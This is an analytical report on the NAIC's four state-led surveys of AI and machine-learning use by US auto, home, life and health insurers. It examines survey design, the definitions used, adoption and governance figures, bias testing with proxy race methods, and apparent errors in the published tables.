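# The NAIC surveys of how US insurers use AI and machine learning

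## How the surveys were designed and who had to answer

US states, rather than the federal government, do most insurance regulation. Each state has a department that licenses insurers and can examine how they treat customers. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) is the standard-setting body of the officials who run those departments. It cannot make law, so each state can adopt or ignore what it drafts. When several states want the same information from insurers, they can send one joint request through the NAIC, as they did for property insurance in the NAIC's *States Issue Property & Casualty Market Intelligence Data Call* (2024).

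Between 2021 and 2025, groups of states used that arrangement to ask auto, home, life and health insurers how they use artificial intelligence and machine learning (AI/ML). The states collected the answers for the NAIC's Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group (the Working Group), whose job is to research insurers' use of big data and AI, evaluate the existing rules and recommend next steps. Its parent committee, on innovation, cybersecurity and technology, was the NAIC's first new lettered committee in roughly twenty years, according to McDermott's *Insurance Regulators Examine Private Passenger Auto Insurance*.

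*Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, the NAIC staff report on the life survey by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, repeats the five objectives that the Working Group's predecessor set at the outset. Regulators wanted to learn directly from the industry what was happening, get a sense of the current risk and how insurers were managing it, gather information on trends, inform a regulatory approach, and learn from each survey how to improve the next. The third and fifth objectives are in tension, because tracking a trend requires asking the same kind of company the same questions twice, while improving the questions means changing them, which the regulators did.

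### The four surveys

The auto survey went out first, and insurers had a month to reply, according to the NAIC's *Data Call* page for private passenger auto. Kevin Gaffney, then Vermont's insurance commissioner, compared the first three surveys at a December 2023 meeting. *Life Insurance AI/ML Survey Results* (Gaffney, 2023) gives their response counts and report dates. Humphreys (2025), Pennsylvania's commissioner, reported the health results in a May 2025 memo, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*.

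| Survey | Call letter | Answers due | Reported | States | Companies that had to answer | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | 28 Sept 2021 | 28 Oct 2021 | Dec 2022 | 9 | At least $75 million in national private passenger auto premium for 2020 | 193 |
| Home | Planned for about 15 Oct 2022 | 15 Dec 2022 | Aug 2023 | 10 | At least $50 million in national home premium for 2020 | 194 |
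| Life | 3 May 2023 | 30 June 2023 | Dec 2023 | 14 | At least $250 million in national life premium for 2021, or 10,000 lives covered by issuing term insurance that year, or an identified insurtech | 161 |
| Health | 31 Oct 2024 | 22 Jan 2025 | May 2025 | 16 | More than $250 million in national earned premium for 2023, or a significant market share in a surveyed line in a participating state | 93 |

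The life row joins the premium test and the term-insurance test with "or" because both the staff report and NAIC's *Data Call* page for the life survey present them as alternatives. Gaffney's slide joins them with "and", which would describe a much narrower group.

Seven states took part in all four surveys: Connecticut, Illinois, Iowa, Louisiana, North Dakota, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Rhode Island took part in the first three and Nevada in the first two. Vermont joined with the home survey; Colorado, Minnesota, Nebraska, Oregon and Virginia with the life survey; and Maryland, Oklahoma and West Virginia with the health survey. California, Texas, Florida and New York, the four most populous states, took part in none. The surveys still covered some business in those states, because NAIC's *Data Call* pages for all four surveys specify that responses were national in scope. An insurer with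 a few customers in Iowa and most of its business in Texas had to report on all of its business, but an insurer of any size that sold only in Texas fell outside the surveys.

The surveys also left out some types of insurance. The auto survey covered private passenger cars but not commercial fleets, and the life survey excluded annuities. In health, regulators asked only about comprehensive major medical cover and student plans, so the results don't include short-term medical policies or the federal employees' programme.

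### What market conduct authority adds

The states sent the surveys under their market conduct authority, the legal power to examine how an insurer treats its customers, so companies that met the criteria had to reply. In March 2023, three months after the home insurance survey was due, regulators were still waiting for eight of the 194 insurers on their list, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulators pursue more data on industry use of AI*. NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group Meeting Summary Report* (2023) lists 194 completed surveys, so all the insurers had apparently answered by August, a response rate few voluntary surveys come close to.

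The regulators' authority also covers proprietary information that an insurer has promised a vendor to keep secret. NAIC's *Health Insurance AI/ML Survey FAQs* (2024) states that a vendor contract cannot stop a company from disclosing such information to the regulators, because information an insurer uses in the business of insurance already falls under the states' regulatory authority, whatever the contract provides. It adds that such a contract "might be void for public policy reasons". However, the health survey did not seek the trade-secret details of insurers' techniques, according to NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Health Insurance Survey Filing Guidance and Data Definitions* (2024).

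In return, the companies received two promises. The first is that their individual answers stay confidential and the public sees only combined results. A state outside the participating group can obtain the responses only under a data-sharing agreement that restricts their use. The second is that the requesting states will not use the data to judge whether a company complies with the law. This promise appears in both the life report, by DeFrain and colleagues, and *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues.

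These promises gave companies less reason to shade their answers for fear of a penalty, but they keep anyone outside the regulators from checking an answer against the company that gave it. Humphreys notes that regulators also collected information that they left out of the health memo because it is confidential. The compliance promise does not rule out further questions. Of the 94 life insurers to which the question applied, 23 reported using automated machine learning tools such as DataRobot, and DeFrain and colleagues say regulators may follow up with them.

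### What counted as AI/ML

The core definition of AI/ML changed little between surveys. It covered automated processes in which a system begins to recognise patterns without being specifically programmed to reach a predetermined result. Regulators contrasted this with a standard algorithm, a set of rules that a computer executes in a predetermined way. Carrier Management (2024) reports that regulators were looking for "advanced AI", or models dating from after 2000, in the auto and home surveys, and that this definition differs from the one in the NAIC's later Model Bulletin on insurers' AI.

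For the life and health surveys, the definition came with a list of typical features: adapting to new data without manual intervention, deep neural networks, speech and image recognition, and chatbots without preprogrammed prompts. It excludes scorecards that map a customer's characteristics to a decision in a fixed way, tables that assign points or factors to risk classes, and phone menus that steer callers through recorded prompts. The NAIC guidance for health insurers also excludes systems that run solely on preprogrammed "if A, then B" rules, though an AI/ML system that uses a scorecard's output as an input still counts as AI/ML.

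The change that matters most for comparing the surveys concerns the generalized linear model (GLM), a long-established statistical tool of insurance pricing. A GLM estimates an outcome, such as the expected cost of a customer's claims, from a weighted combination of characteristics. In a common pricing version,

log(expected cost) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where the x's stand for things like age or territory. An analyst chooses the x's and the shape of the formula; the b's come from fitting the formula to past claims. So there is a case for either label. The weights are learned from data, as in machine learning, but a person has fixed everything else beforehand. The regulators in effect took both sides. They excluded GLMs, and the related generalized additive models, from the auto and home surveys and included them in life and health, as Humphreys spells out.

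Suppose an insurer sells both auto and life cover, and its only sophisticated model is a GLM that it uses to set prices. The auto and life businesses would usually be separate licensed companies, each filing its own response. In October 2021, the auto company correctly answers that it does not use AI/ML. In June 2023, the life company has to answer that it does, even though the insurer's technology has not changed and the life company's model is of the same type, perhaps built by the same actuaries.

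When life insurers listed the techniques behind the models they use to set pricing assumptions, 12 of the 45 entries fell under "other", which DeFrain and colleagues label "mostly GLMs", and another 13 were regression. None was a neural network. Other things equal, the wider definition must therefore push the life and health adoption figures up relative to auto and home. The size of this effect can't be worked out from the published totals, because a company whose only model was a GLM gave the same "yes" as a company running something far newer.

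The boundary is not entirely clear even within the life survey. Insurers often turn a fitted GLM into a table of rating factors before they use it, and the survey excludes tables of factors, so a careful respondent could arguably have reported such a model or left it out. The Working Group was still considering the subject on 22 July 2026, when it heard a panel of actuarial organisations on GLMs and AI governance, according to NAIC minutes.

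### The life survey, step by step

The life survey is the easiest to follow from selection to result. In March 2023 regulators planned to send it to 192 companies, as InsuranceNewsNet reported; in the staff report the number that met the criteria is 179. Sixteen of these were exempt, for reasons that DeFrain and colleagues describe only as various. The other 163 faced three screening questions, in order:

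1. Does the company use AI/ML, as defined?
2. If not, does it plan to?
3. If not, is it exploring the use of AI/ML?

A "yes" at any point ended the screening and led to the full questionnaire. Seventy-six companies said yes to the first question, eight to the second and ten to the third, for a total of 94. Another 67 said no to all three and only had to give their reasons. The 161 responses in the table above are the 94 plus the 67, and exclude two companies that left the survey incomplete.

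The figure to cite for companies that neither use AI/ML nor plan to use or explore it is 67, not the 85 given in the text of the staff report. Reaching 85 requires adding the 16 exempt companies and the two incomplete ones, and none of those 18 is recorded as having answered "no".

The NAIC guidance for the health survey, which had the same three steps, gives specific definitions of "use", "plan" and "explore". A company uses AI/ML if it is actively implementing it in insurance operations. It plans to use AI/ML if it has finished the research and has a model that is not yet live, with a tentative or confirmed plan to implement it. It is exploring AI/ML if it is actively researching the benefits. "Your company" includes affiliates and any contracted vendor working on the company's behalf, so an insurer could not properly answer "no" just because someone else ran the model.

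The 94 life insurers then went through the business use by use. A company that used AI/ML for none of the main product types (term, whole, and universal or variable life) skipped the pricing and underwriting questions and went on to marketing, risk management and governance. For each use, such as deciding an applicant's risk class, a company first answered whether it was using, planning or exploring AI/ML. If so, it gave the highest stage it had reached, from research through proof of concept and prototype to production. It then named each model and reported the technique, who had built it, whether it had governance in place, and how much it influenced the decision. The three main levels of influence were automation, where the model acts without a person; augmentation, where it suggests an answer to a person; and support, where it only supplies information. Companies could also add comments,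 an option pilot participants had requested.

The base for the figures changes from one question to the next. For setting pricing assumptions, 50 companies answered the opening question and 27 said yes. Of those 27, 21 had reached production. The entries on decision influence add up to 47 because they count models, and one company can have several.

### How far the answers can be taken

The design is strong for large insurers in the participating states. The life survey received 161 usable responses from 163 non-exempt companies, and the home insurance survey apparently received responses from all of them, so there is little risk that the results reflect only companies enthusiastic about AI. The health survey's response rate can't be checked in the same way, because DeFrain and colleagues give 93 as both the number of surveys issued and the number of companies that took part.

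The results may not hold for small insurers, because the thresholds excluded most of them and they may well differ from large ones in staff, data and money for software. The percentages also give every company equal weight, so an auto insurer just over the $75 million threshold counts as much as the market leader. Regulators wanted one response per licensed company, not per group. In the health report, one long description of claims-processing tools appears three times, word for word, which suggests that sister companies pasted in a shared answer. If so, the report counts one decision to adopt as three companies.

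The companies reported their own answers. NAIC staff looked for inaccuracies in the data, but the published reports describe no inspection of the models. Companies also did not always understand the instructions. One health insurer explained that it did not use AI/ML itself but had contracts with vendors who did, which on a plain reading of "your company" should have been a yes. Errors could also arise in the life and health surveys because anyone at the company with the link could fill in any section, and a later entry overwrote an earlier one.

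Each line of insurance has been surveyed only once, so the results cannot show whether adoption in any of them rose or fell. The auto answers date from October 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT, and the newest answers, from health insurers, are almost two years old. The four surveys cannot be read as a trend either, because the line of business, the definition and the questions all changed. Claims handling was a main heading in the auto and home surveys, but in the life survey it appears only among the other areas that companies wrote in. The health survey lists it as one of ten operational areas, alongside prior authorization (the approval a health insurer requires before some treatments), which has no counterpart in the other three surveys.

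## How to read the figures on AI use

The four surveys share one measure of adoption, the percentage of responding insurers that use AI/ML, plan to use it or are exploring it. Humphreys gives this as 88% for auto, 70% for home, 58% for life and 92% for health. An insurer with a small team researching chatbots counts the same as one whose models approve applications, so quoting these figures as the share of insurers "using AI" overstates current use.

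| Survey | Use, plan or explore | Use now |
|---|---|---|
| Auto | 169 of 193 (88%) | At least 135 of 193 (70%) |
| Home | 136 of 194 (70%) | At least 54% |
| Life | 94 of 161 (58%) | 76 of 161 (47%) |
| Health | 86 of 93 (92%) | 78 of 93 (84%) |

For auto and home, the last column shows the share of insurers that used AI/ML in claims, the most common use in both. The true share of insurers using AI/ML is between that minimum and the broader figure.

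The health report by DeFrain and colleagues opens with the share of companies already using AI/ML, which is 84%. Another three companies were planning to use it and five were exploring it, bringing the total to 86 companies. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) compares the 84% with the broad figures for auto, home and life insurers, and describes all four as including planned use and exploration. This makes health insurers appear to be behind auto insurers, but they are ahead when both are measured the same way. The NAIC has also publicised a figure of "nearly 92%" for health insurers, but this is the share with governance principles modelled on the NAIC's, not the share using AI/ML.

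Sources on the life insurance survey use 42% for two different measures. DeFrain and colleagues report that 42% of companies use AI/ML now, dividing the 76 users by all 179 companies selected, including the exempt ones. In Gaffney's slides, 42% is the share of the 161 respondents that neither use AI/ML nor plan to use or explore it.

Life insurers' last place is fairly secure. Their survey counted GLMs as AI/ML and took place after the auto and home surveys, both of which should have raised their figure. Health insurers' four-point lead over auto insurers is much weaker evidence of a real difference, because the health survey used a wider definition of AI/ML and came three years later.

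Of the 67 life insurers that answered no throughout, 48 said they had "no compelling business reason" to use the technology. Insurers could choose several reasons, and 31 cited a lack of resources and expertise, 31 cited old computer systems and 21 were waiting for regulatory guidance. One wrote that a canned response "does not display empathy".

### Where insurers use models

The auto and home surveys use the same definition and headings, so their results can be compared. In the table, the "in use" figures for home come from NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2023). The wider figures, from Cole and colleagues, also count models under construction (not yet in production).

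| Function | Auto: in use | Auto: in use or under construction | Home: in use | Home: in use or under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 70% | 80% | 54% | 60% |
| Marketing | 50% | 53% | 47% | 53% |
| Fraud detection | 49% | 58% | 42% | 55% |
| Rating | 27% | 40% | 35% | 46% |
| Underwriting | 18% | 31% | 47% | 62% |
| Loss prevention | 2% | 8% | 14% | 18% |

Gaffney told regulators in August 2023 that insurers reported less advanced AI in rating and underwriting because state insurance departments require transparency there, according to Hilton (2023), in *NAIC*. This explanation fits the auto figures but fits the home figures less well, because underwriting ties with marketing for second place among home insurers. That may be partly because home insurers count tasks more routine than deciding whom to insure as underwriting. Cole and colleagues report that home insurers use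 or plan to use models to check policy details for accuracy and to process renewals.

For life insurance, Gaffney's slides show marketing with 36% of the models in use, underwriting with 34%, pricing with 18% and risk management with 11%. These percentages appear not to count models at all. They can be reproduced from a table in the life report that seems to contain an error. The table is meant to show how long insurers have had AI/ML in each area (the life report does not give the sums in the last column):

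| Area | N/A | Under 1 year | 1–3 years | Over 3 years | Sum of the three periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 19 | 57 | 14 | 57 | 128 |
| Underwriting | 22 | 54 | 13 | 54 | 121 |
| Pricing | 47 | 29 | 6 | 29 | 64 |
| Risk management | 60 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 40 |

The "under 1 year" and "over 3 years" columns are identical, and in every row "N/A" and "under 1 year" add up to 76, the number of life insurers that use AI/ML now. The most likely explanation is that someone entered each row's total number of current users in two of the columns for length of use. The 57 for marketing, for example, would then be the number of current users with any AI/ML in marketing.

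The four sums total 353, and their shares of that total are 36%, 34%, 18% and 11%, matching the slides. Cole and colleagues use the same sums to report that 128 life insurers (80%) use or expect to use AI/ML in marketing, and 121 (75%) in underwriting. Neither percentage can be right, because only 94 life insurers completed the full questionnaire.

Counting the repeated column once changes each share by at most about one percentage point, so the order of the four areas stays the same. However, the staff report's remark that a significant number of models had been running for three years or more no longer holds. If the explanation above is correct, about 35% of responding life insurers used AI/ML in marketing and 34% in underwriting.

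For the life report's figures on single uses, it also matters which insurers were counted. Of 49 insurers, 35 (71%) said they were using, planning or exploring AI/ML for automated approval or denial of applications, and 29 had it in production. But the survey asked this only of insurers that used AI/ML for one of the main life products. Those 29 are 18% of all 161 respondents.

### What the health percentages are percentages of

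Humphreys gives a percentage "in production" for each of ten operational areas in health insurance and calls the list a breakdown of the models insurers have implemented. The figures add up to 568%, so they cannot be shares of a single total.

The staff report gives the counts behind these percentages. For each area, a company could answer that AI/ML was already in production, give a period in which it expected to have it in production, or answer "N/A". For strategic operations, 52 companies were in production, 14 expected to be later and 27 answered "N/A". Humphreys's 79% appears to be 52 divided by the 66 companies that did not answer "N/A", whereas 52 is 56% of all 93 respondents. For prior authorization, the 29% appears to be 18 of 62, and 18 of 93 is 19%. Leaving out the "N/A" answers also reproduces the other eight percentages.

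| Operational area | In production | In production or planned | Humphreys's figure | Share of all 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic operations | 52 | 66 | 79% | 56% |
| Utilization, severity and quality management | 42 | 60 | 70% | 45% |
| Fraud detection | 42 | 60 | 70% | 45% |
| Sales and marketing | 37 | 53 | 70% | 40% |
| Claims adjudication | 31 | 50 | 62% | 33% |
| Data processing | 35 | 58 | 60% | 38% |
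| Risk adjustment | 29 | 58 | 50% | 31% |
| Risk management | 21 | 51 | 41% | 23% |
| Product pricing and plan design | 22 | 59 | 37% | 24% |
| Prior authorization | 18 | 62 | 29% | 19% |

DeFrain and colleagues state that the question went to the 81 companies using or planning to use AI/ML, and that a company could choose more than one answer. Yet every row of their table adds up to 93, the total if all 93 respondents had given one answer each. The rows for utilization management (judging whether treatment is necessary and appropriate) and fraud detection also match in every column, which could be chance or a copying error.

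Either base is legitimate. Humphreys's figures show how far insurers interested in an area have progressed, while the last column shows how common live AI/ML is among large health insurers, which is what most people quoting the numbers want to know. The choice of base also affects the ranking, with data processing moving ahead of claims adjudication when all 93 insurers are counted.

The 22 companies in the pricing row must be using AI/ML for something other than calculating the factors that go into premiums. Humphreys notes that no company had a model in production for that. These companies are probably using it for plan design, since eight insurers selling individual plans had models in production for designing plans for particular groups of members.

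### How much the models decide

Gaffney's slides also compare how much influence models have in auto, home and life insurance. The percentages are shares of models, not of insurers.

| Models | Automate | Augment | Support | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing and underwriting: auto | 38% | 31% | 26% | 5% |
| Pricing and underwriting: home | 47% | 14% | 38% | 1% |
| Pricing and underwriting: life | 48% | 16% | 14% | 22% |
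| Marketing: auto | 52% | 30% | 17% | 1% |
| Marketing: home | 26% | 55% | 19% | 0% |
| Marketing: life | 18% | 55% | 23% | 4% |

Auto insurers stand out for automating marketing, where a mistake usually means a poorly targeted advertisement. Gaffney calls life and home "roughly similar", which is true of marketing. In pricing and underwriting, life and home insurers automate nearly equal shares of their models, but 38% of home models only supply information, compared with 14% of life models, and life insurers classify 22% of theirs as "other".

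The life row for pricing and underwriting also seems to leave out pricing. The staff report lists the level of influence for each use, and the five underwriting uses add up to 217 entries: 105 automation (48%), 34 augmentation (16%), 30 support (14%) and 48 other (22%). The slide gives the same percentages. Including the 47 entries for setting pricing assumptions, only five of them automated, lowers the automated share to 42%. "Nearly half" is therefore a fair description of life underwriting models, but not of pricing and underwriting together.

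It is not entirely clear what respondents meant by automation. The life survey defined it as "no human intervention on execution", which could describe a model that runs by itself and then passes its result to a person. Of the 38 entries for models that feed into *non-automated* approvals and denials, insurers classified 11 as automated. The automated shares may therefore overstate how often a model makes the final decision.

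The auto survey had more specific questions about claims, and Hilton (2023) quotes the results in *NAIC survey*. Of the 135 auto insurers with AI/ML in claims, 96 used it to give information to the staff who assess claims, 58 to assign claims, 55 to evaluate images of damage and 50 to determine settlement amounts. Nine used models to approve claims and none used them to deny claims. The last figure is somewhat reassuring, but customers can also lose money if a model sets their settlement too low.

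### Prior authorization: approvals and denials

In health insurance, the difference between approving and denying matters more because a denial can delay or prevent treatment. The survey had separate questions about approvals and denials for the 76 insurers that sell individual health plans.

| Use of AI/ML in reviewing requests | Use, plan or explore | In production | Research, proof of concept or prototype |
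|---|---|---|---|
| For approval | 52 (68%) | 29 (38%) | 23 |
| For denial | 9 (12%) | 4 (5%) | 5 |

The summary of the health report states that 12% of companies use AI to deny prior authorizations. That 12% is nine companies, five of which were still at the research stage. The pattern in group plans is similar. Of 67 insurers selling to small employers, 47 were using, planning or exploring AI/ML for approvals and seven for denials. Of 66 selling to larger employers, 45 were doing so for approvals and five for denials. These counts can't be added because one company may sell all three kinds of plan.

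Consumer representatives who advise the NAIC had warned about AI before the survey went out. Araullo reports in *NAIC highlights AI challenges in health insurance sector* that Wayne Turner of the National Health Law Program said AI was "causing harm, particularly in the health insurance space", though he accepted that many uses were effective. Turner said prior authorization was one of the features that set health apart from other insurance. The representatives wanted human oversight built into these systems, a way to appeal, and clear responsibility when a patient is wrongly refused.

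Several insurers wrote in the survey that people make the decisions to deny requests. One described a model meant to approve a request automatically or send it for normal human review, "NOT to deny authorizations". Another, whose pharmacy vendor runs every request through machine learning models, wrote that a human makes any denial. A third wrote that staff have the final say in all clinical decisions that would deny or reduce a service.

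The insurers' statements and Turner's concern can both be correct. A model that only approves still determines which patients wait for a reviewer, and a reviewer can rely heavily on a model's output. *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* (Hilton, 2025) describes an investigation in which the health news outlet STAT alleged that UnitedHealth managers told clinical employees to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm projected. If so, people made those decisions but had little room to depart from the algorithm's projection. Four insurers with live denial models could still affect many patients, because the count does not reflect how many members each one covers.

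The count of 29 insurers with approval models in production also conflicts with the table of operational areas, which should include all 29 but shows only 18 companies of any kind with prior authorization AI/ML in production. Different employees may have answered the two questions, or some companies may have left vendors' models out of the general one, but the published results don't explain the difference. The 29 is the better figure to cite because it comes from a specific question about a specific product. It also casts doubt on prior authorization's last place among the ten areas, since 29 of 93 would be 31%, level with risk adjustment.

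### How far the figures have aged

Hilton reports that in March 2025 Humphreys acknowledged that the time between the first and latest surveys affects the comparison, since AI "has been moving pretty quickly". More than a year and a half later, all four sets of figures probably underestimate current use, especially the auto figures.

Newer surveys exist, but none repeats the NAIC's questions with the same companies. In October 2026, the rating agency Moody's found that two-thirds of North American insurers and brokers had AI in production across core operations (Recamara, 2026, *AI now mainstream at North American insurers*). That sample includes brokers, which the NAIC surveys did not cover, and Moody's has no legal power to make companies answer. Comparing its figure with the NAIC's 84% for health insurers or 47% for life insurers would not show how AI use has changed over time.

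Another rating agency, AM Best, found a lower rate in 2026. Insurance Business' *AI ambition outpaces insurer readiness, AM Best finds* reports that 41% of respondents said their organisations were actively using AI across core business areas. Live use was highest in IT and developer productivity, at 38%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Most Insurers Expect AI to Transform Their Business*. None of the NAIC surveys had a main heading for that kind of work, so even an exact repeat of them could miss much of the recent growth in AI use.

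Results also depend on who answers. In a BlackRock survey of 463 insurance executives, top executives saw more AI progress than the managers just below them did, by 22 points, according to Insurance Business' *Insurance C-suites see far more AI progress than senior managers do* (2026). The NAIC's definitions of "use", "plan" and "explore" make an optimistic answer less likely than a general question about progress would, but an insurer's answer still depended on what the person filling in the form knew.

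## What insurers report about governance, testing and vendors

The surveys also asked insurers how they control their models. Most of these questions refer to the NAIC AI Principles, the association's general expectation that insurers' AI be fair and ethical, accountable, compliant with the law, transparent, and secure. The answers show whether a company has documented practices that match the principles, but they don't measure whether those practices work. The definitions in the life report by DeFrain and colleagues let each company apply its own meaning of "fairness and ethics", so two insurers could both answer "yes" while holding their models to different standards.

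### Principles and practices

Many auto insurers skipped the governance questions, so there is no reliable auto figure to compare with those for life and health. In the table, the first column comes from Gaffney's slides, the next two from the counts in the life staff report, and the last from Humphreys, whose figures vary across the ten operational areas.

| Documented practice | Life: Gaffney | Life: pricing and underwriting | Life: marketing | Health: range by area |
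|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with laws | 53% | 50% | 45% | 68–76% |
| Accountability for intended and unintended impacts | 53% | 48–50% | 42–44% | 67–74% |
| Resources and knowledge to comply | 60% | 56% | 51% | 73–80% |
| Transparency, notice and appeal | 62% | 59% | 41% | 57–63% |
| Security and traceable decisions | 57% | 52% | 46% | 69–79% |
| Following other standards | 47% | 43% | 41% | 69–75% |

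Gaffney's figures are higher than those for any single area, probably because they count every company that answered "yes" for at least one area. They also cover only the insurers that answered, which Gaffney puts at nearly 60%. That matches the 94 of 161 insurers that completed the full questionnaire. Of those 94, 18 did not yet use AI/ML and so had less reason to have written any rules.

Life insurers reported more governance when they answered model by model. The staff report's entries for pricing and underwriting add up to 262 models, of which 227 (87%) had "model governance" in place. The two results are compatible, since a company can have some form of governance for every model without a documented practice on unintended impacts, for example. The 87% is a share of models, and the question did not specify what the governance had to include.

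The life survey also asked whether companies had documented each of the five NAIC principles. Only three companies answered, and two of them said "yes", so the staff report's remark that two-thirds of respondents were compliant is almost no use as evidence.

Of the 84 health insurers that answered the question, 77 said they had governance principles modelled on the NAIC's. In its press release, NAIC (2025) called this nearly 92% of surveyed health insurers, but 93 took part, so the share of those surveyed is 83%. The NAIC also wrote in the release that insurers use AI/ML to test for drift and bias, but the survey question was whether insurers test their AI/ML for those problems.

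Fewer health insurers had adopted specific practices. Transparency practices were the least common, reported by between 48 and 53 of the 84 insurers. These cover telling consumers what data are in use and giving them a way to appeal when the data are wrong.

The ranges in the health column are safer to cite than the figures for individual areas. Humphreys lists the areas from product pricing to strategic operations, and for five of the six practices the percentages fall or stay level at each step down the list. Real differences between areas are unlikely to produce the same order five times. Companies may have stopped answering partway down the list, or someone may have sorted the counts without moving the labels. Either way, the table is poor evidence that insurers govern pricing models best, especially since some insurers that reported a practice for pricing also said they do not use AI/ML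 there.

The written answers vary widely in substance. One life insurer's entire answer about accountability for legal compliance was "AI Steering Committee", with no description of the committee's duties. Another described legal sign-off at several stages of a model's life, from development to changes after launch. Both count as a "yes" in the survey totals. DeFrain and colleagues also note that many life insurers pasted the same phrase into several answers.

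### Testing for bias and drift

Only the health survey had a set of questions on testing. The health report by DeFrain and colleagues gives these counts:

| Does the company… | Yes | No | Share "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for bias in modelling data | 59 | 25 | 70% |
| Test for bias in outcomes | 63 | 21 | 75% |
| Test for drift | 64 | 20 | 76% |
| Use statistics to infer protected characteristics | 32 | 52 | 38% |
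| Audit its models | 59 | 25 | 70% |
| Document the accuracy of outcomes | 69 | 15 | 82% |
| Document testing for bias | 63 | 21 | 75% |
| Document unfair discrimination | 53 | 31 | 63% |

Drift is the loss of accuracy that can occur when the data a model receives change after training. Humphreys reports 63 "yes" and 25 "no" answers on drift, which add up to 88, while every other row adds up to 84. The staff report's figures of 64 and 20 add up to 84, so they are the better ones.

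Insurers use "audit" to describe very different activities. One runs a daily automated check of how often staff correct a model's output, and another hired an advisory firm in 2023 to assess its whole AI programme. A third, asked to describe its audits, replied that it "does not have specific AI audits at this time". Most audits that companies describe are internal.

The tests for bias in outcomes are more uniform. An insurer typically divides its members by race, sex or age and compares how the model treats each group. It may check whether the model selects similar shares of each group (demographic parity) or makes errors at similar rates across groups (equalized odds). These measures can conflict when the groups have different rates of illness. The survey did not specify which measure a company had to use or how large a gap should count as bias.

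### Testing for racial bias without race data

To compare outcomes by race, an insurer has to know its members' race, and its records may be incomplete. One health insurer described how it fills the gaps:

1. It collects the race information already recorded in administrative and clinical data.
2. Where records are missing or contradict one another, it infers race from other information about the person or family.
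3. For anyone still unclassified, it estimates race from first name, surname and address, and keeps the result only if the probability is at least 0.9.

The insurer can then compare the model's results across the groups. It said that most of the protected characteristics it stores are not inferred.

The third step uses Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). An older version, BISG, uses only surname and address. As *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains, the calculation starts with the racial make-up of people with a given surname, then adjusts it for first name and location:

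P(race | surname, first name, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(place | race)

Suppose there are only two groups, A and B, and 60% of people with a member's surname belong to A. The member's first name is twice as common in A as in B, and the share of A's people who live in the member's neighbourhood is three times the share of B's. The weight for A is 0.6 × 2 × 3 = 3.6, and the weight for B is 0.4. The probability of A is then 3.6 ÷ 4.0, or 90%, just enough to meet the insurer's cut-off. Without the first name, it would be 82%, and the insurer would leave this member unclassified.

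Humphreys reports that insurers cited BIFSG most often, followed by BISG. The staff report includes only seven descriptions of methods. One names BIFSG and three name BISG, so Humphreys's ranking may depend on answers that staff merged or left out. Another insurer uses an area-based deprivation index when it lacks self-reported race. The index measures how poor a neighbourhood is, so a test based on it can miss unequal treatment of people of different races within the same neighbourhood.

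One of BIFSG's weaknesses is that its lists leave out rarer names, including those of some people a bias test is supposed to protect. The latest Census lists, from April 2026, cover 156,620 surnames and 53,616 first names that at least 100 people had in the 2020 Census, according to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026). *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that leaving out rarer names excludes many minority surnames.

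The formula also assumes that names and places are unrelated within a racial group. The assumption fails if, for example, people from one country share surnames and settle in the same towns, while others in the same broad racial category live elsewhere.

Accuracy also differs between groups. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* (2025) tested BIFSG on patient records, using a score on which 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. The method scored 93.6 for Hispanic patients but 67.5 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and prevalence estimates based on it were often too high for minority groups. An insurer's test could therefore be reasonable for one group but nearly useless for another.

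The 0.9 cut-off reduces misclassification, but it also limits the test to people whose names and addresses are most typical of their group. A Black member with a common surname in a mixed neighbourhood is likely to be excluded, so the test provides little evidence of how the model treats similar people. Assigning everyone to their most likely group does not solve the problem either. *STRATA* (2025) cites a finding that errors in estimated race distorted measured gaps in small-business loan approvals by up to 43%.

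A better approach is to keep the probabilities and count the member in the example as 90% A and 10% B. One health insurer appears to do this, writing that it imputes "distributions (not classes)". *ℓBISG* (2026) notes that probabilities can give unbiased estimates where fixed classifications would not. But a simple weighted average is reliable only if race has no further connection with the outcome once name and address are known, and a model that disadvantages one race may well violate that condition.

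### What the other bias tests can detect

Sixty-three health insurers test outcomes for bias, but only 32 infer protected characteristics, so at least 31 test without inferring any. Their tests can still be useful, because insurers know most members' age and sex. Some also have race data that members reported themselves, and an insurer with good records has little need for BIFSG.

If the records are patchy, however, a test based on them covers only the members who reported their race, and they may differ from those who did not. An insurer with no race data can detect bias by age or sex but cannot measure a racial gap directly. The survey had no question about how complete companies' race data were, so the published results do not show how many of the 63 could find a racial gap if there was one. Some companies' answers were too vague to help, such as "We use industry standard approach to test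 for bias".

The report's summary also states that 14% of companies use AI to infer sensitive data such as race. This figure appears to come from the 11 of 76 insurers selling individual plans that reported doing so in their data processing. For inferring protected characteristics, the figure to cite is 32 of 84 companies (38%), because that question covered each company's whole business.

### How much comes from vendors

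According to published accounts, the auto survey counted 2,531 models, and more than 70 outside vendors supplied about 40% of them. For life insurance, Gaffney reports that third parties developed 56% of marketing models and 54% of pricing and underwriting models.

Like Gaffney's figure for automation, the 54% seems to cover only underwriting, since the five underwriting uses in the staff report add up to 117 third-party models and 98 internal ones. Including the models for setting pricing assumptions, which are mostly internal, lowers the third-party share to 49%.

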